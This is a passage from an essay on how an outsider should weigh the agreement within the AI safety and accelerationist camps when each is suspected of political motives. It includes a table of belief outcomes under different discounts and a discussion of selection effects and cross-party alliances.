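| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 14% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6% |

If the outsider discounts both groups equally, the groups' opinions cancel out and the outsider stays at 20%. If the discounts differ but both are substantial, the outsider ends up between 14% and 28%, which is still fairly close to 20%. The extreme results come from discounting only one side. The outsider ends up at 48% after looking for political motives only among the dismissive, and at 6% after looking for them only among the concerned, although the opinions are the same in both cases.

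The real camps are harder to assess than two departments, since many people join the AI safety community or the accelerationists because of what they already think about AI. Agreement within each camp is therefore weak evidence, even apart from its politics. Critics who focus on either camp's politics may be right to distrust its unanimity but wrong about the main cause of that unanimity.

Both camps also have some support from across the political spectrum. The concerned camp includes Bannon and Rice, and the dismissive camp includes libertarian investors and writers for socialist magazines. By the reasoning above, each of these alliances should count for more than a politically uniform group of the same size. But many of the investors expect AI to become immensely powerful and think this will be wonderful, while many of the magazine writers think it will never amount to much. Each group's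 reason for dismissing the danger implies that the other's is wrong, so neither adds much support to the other's case.
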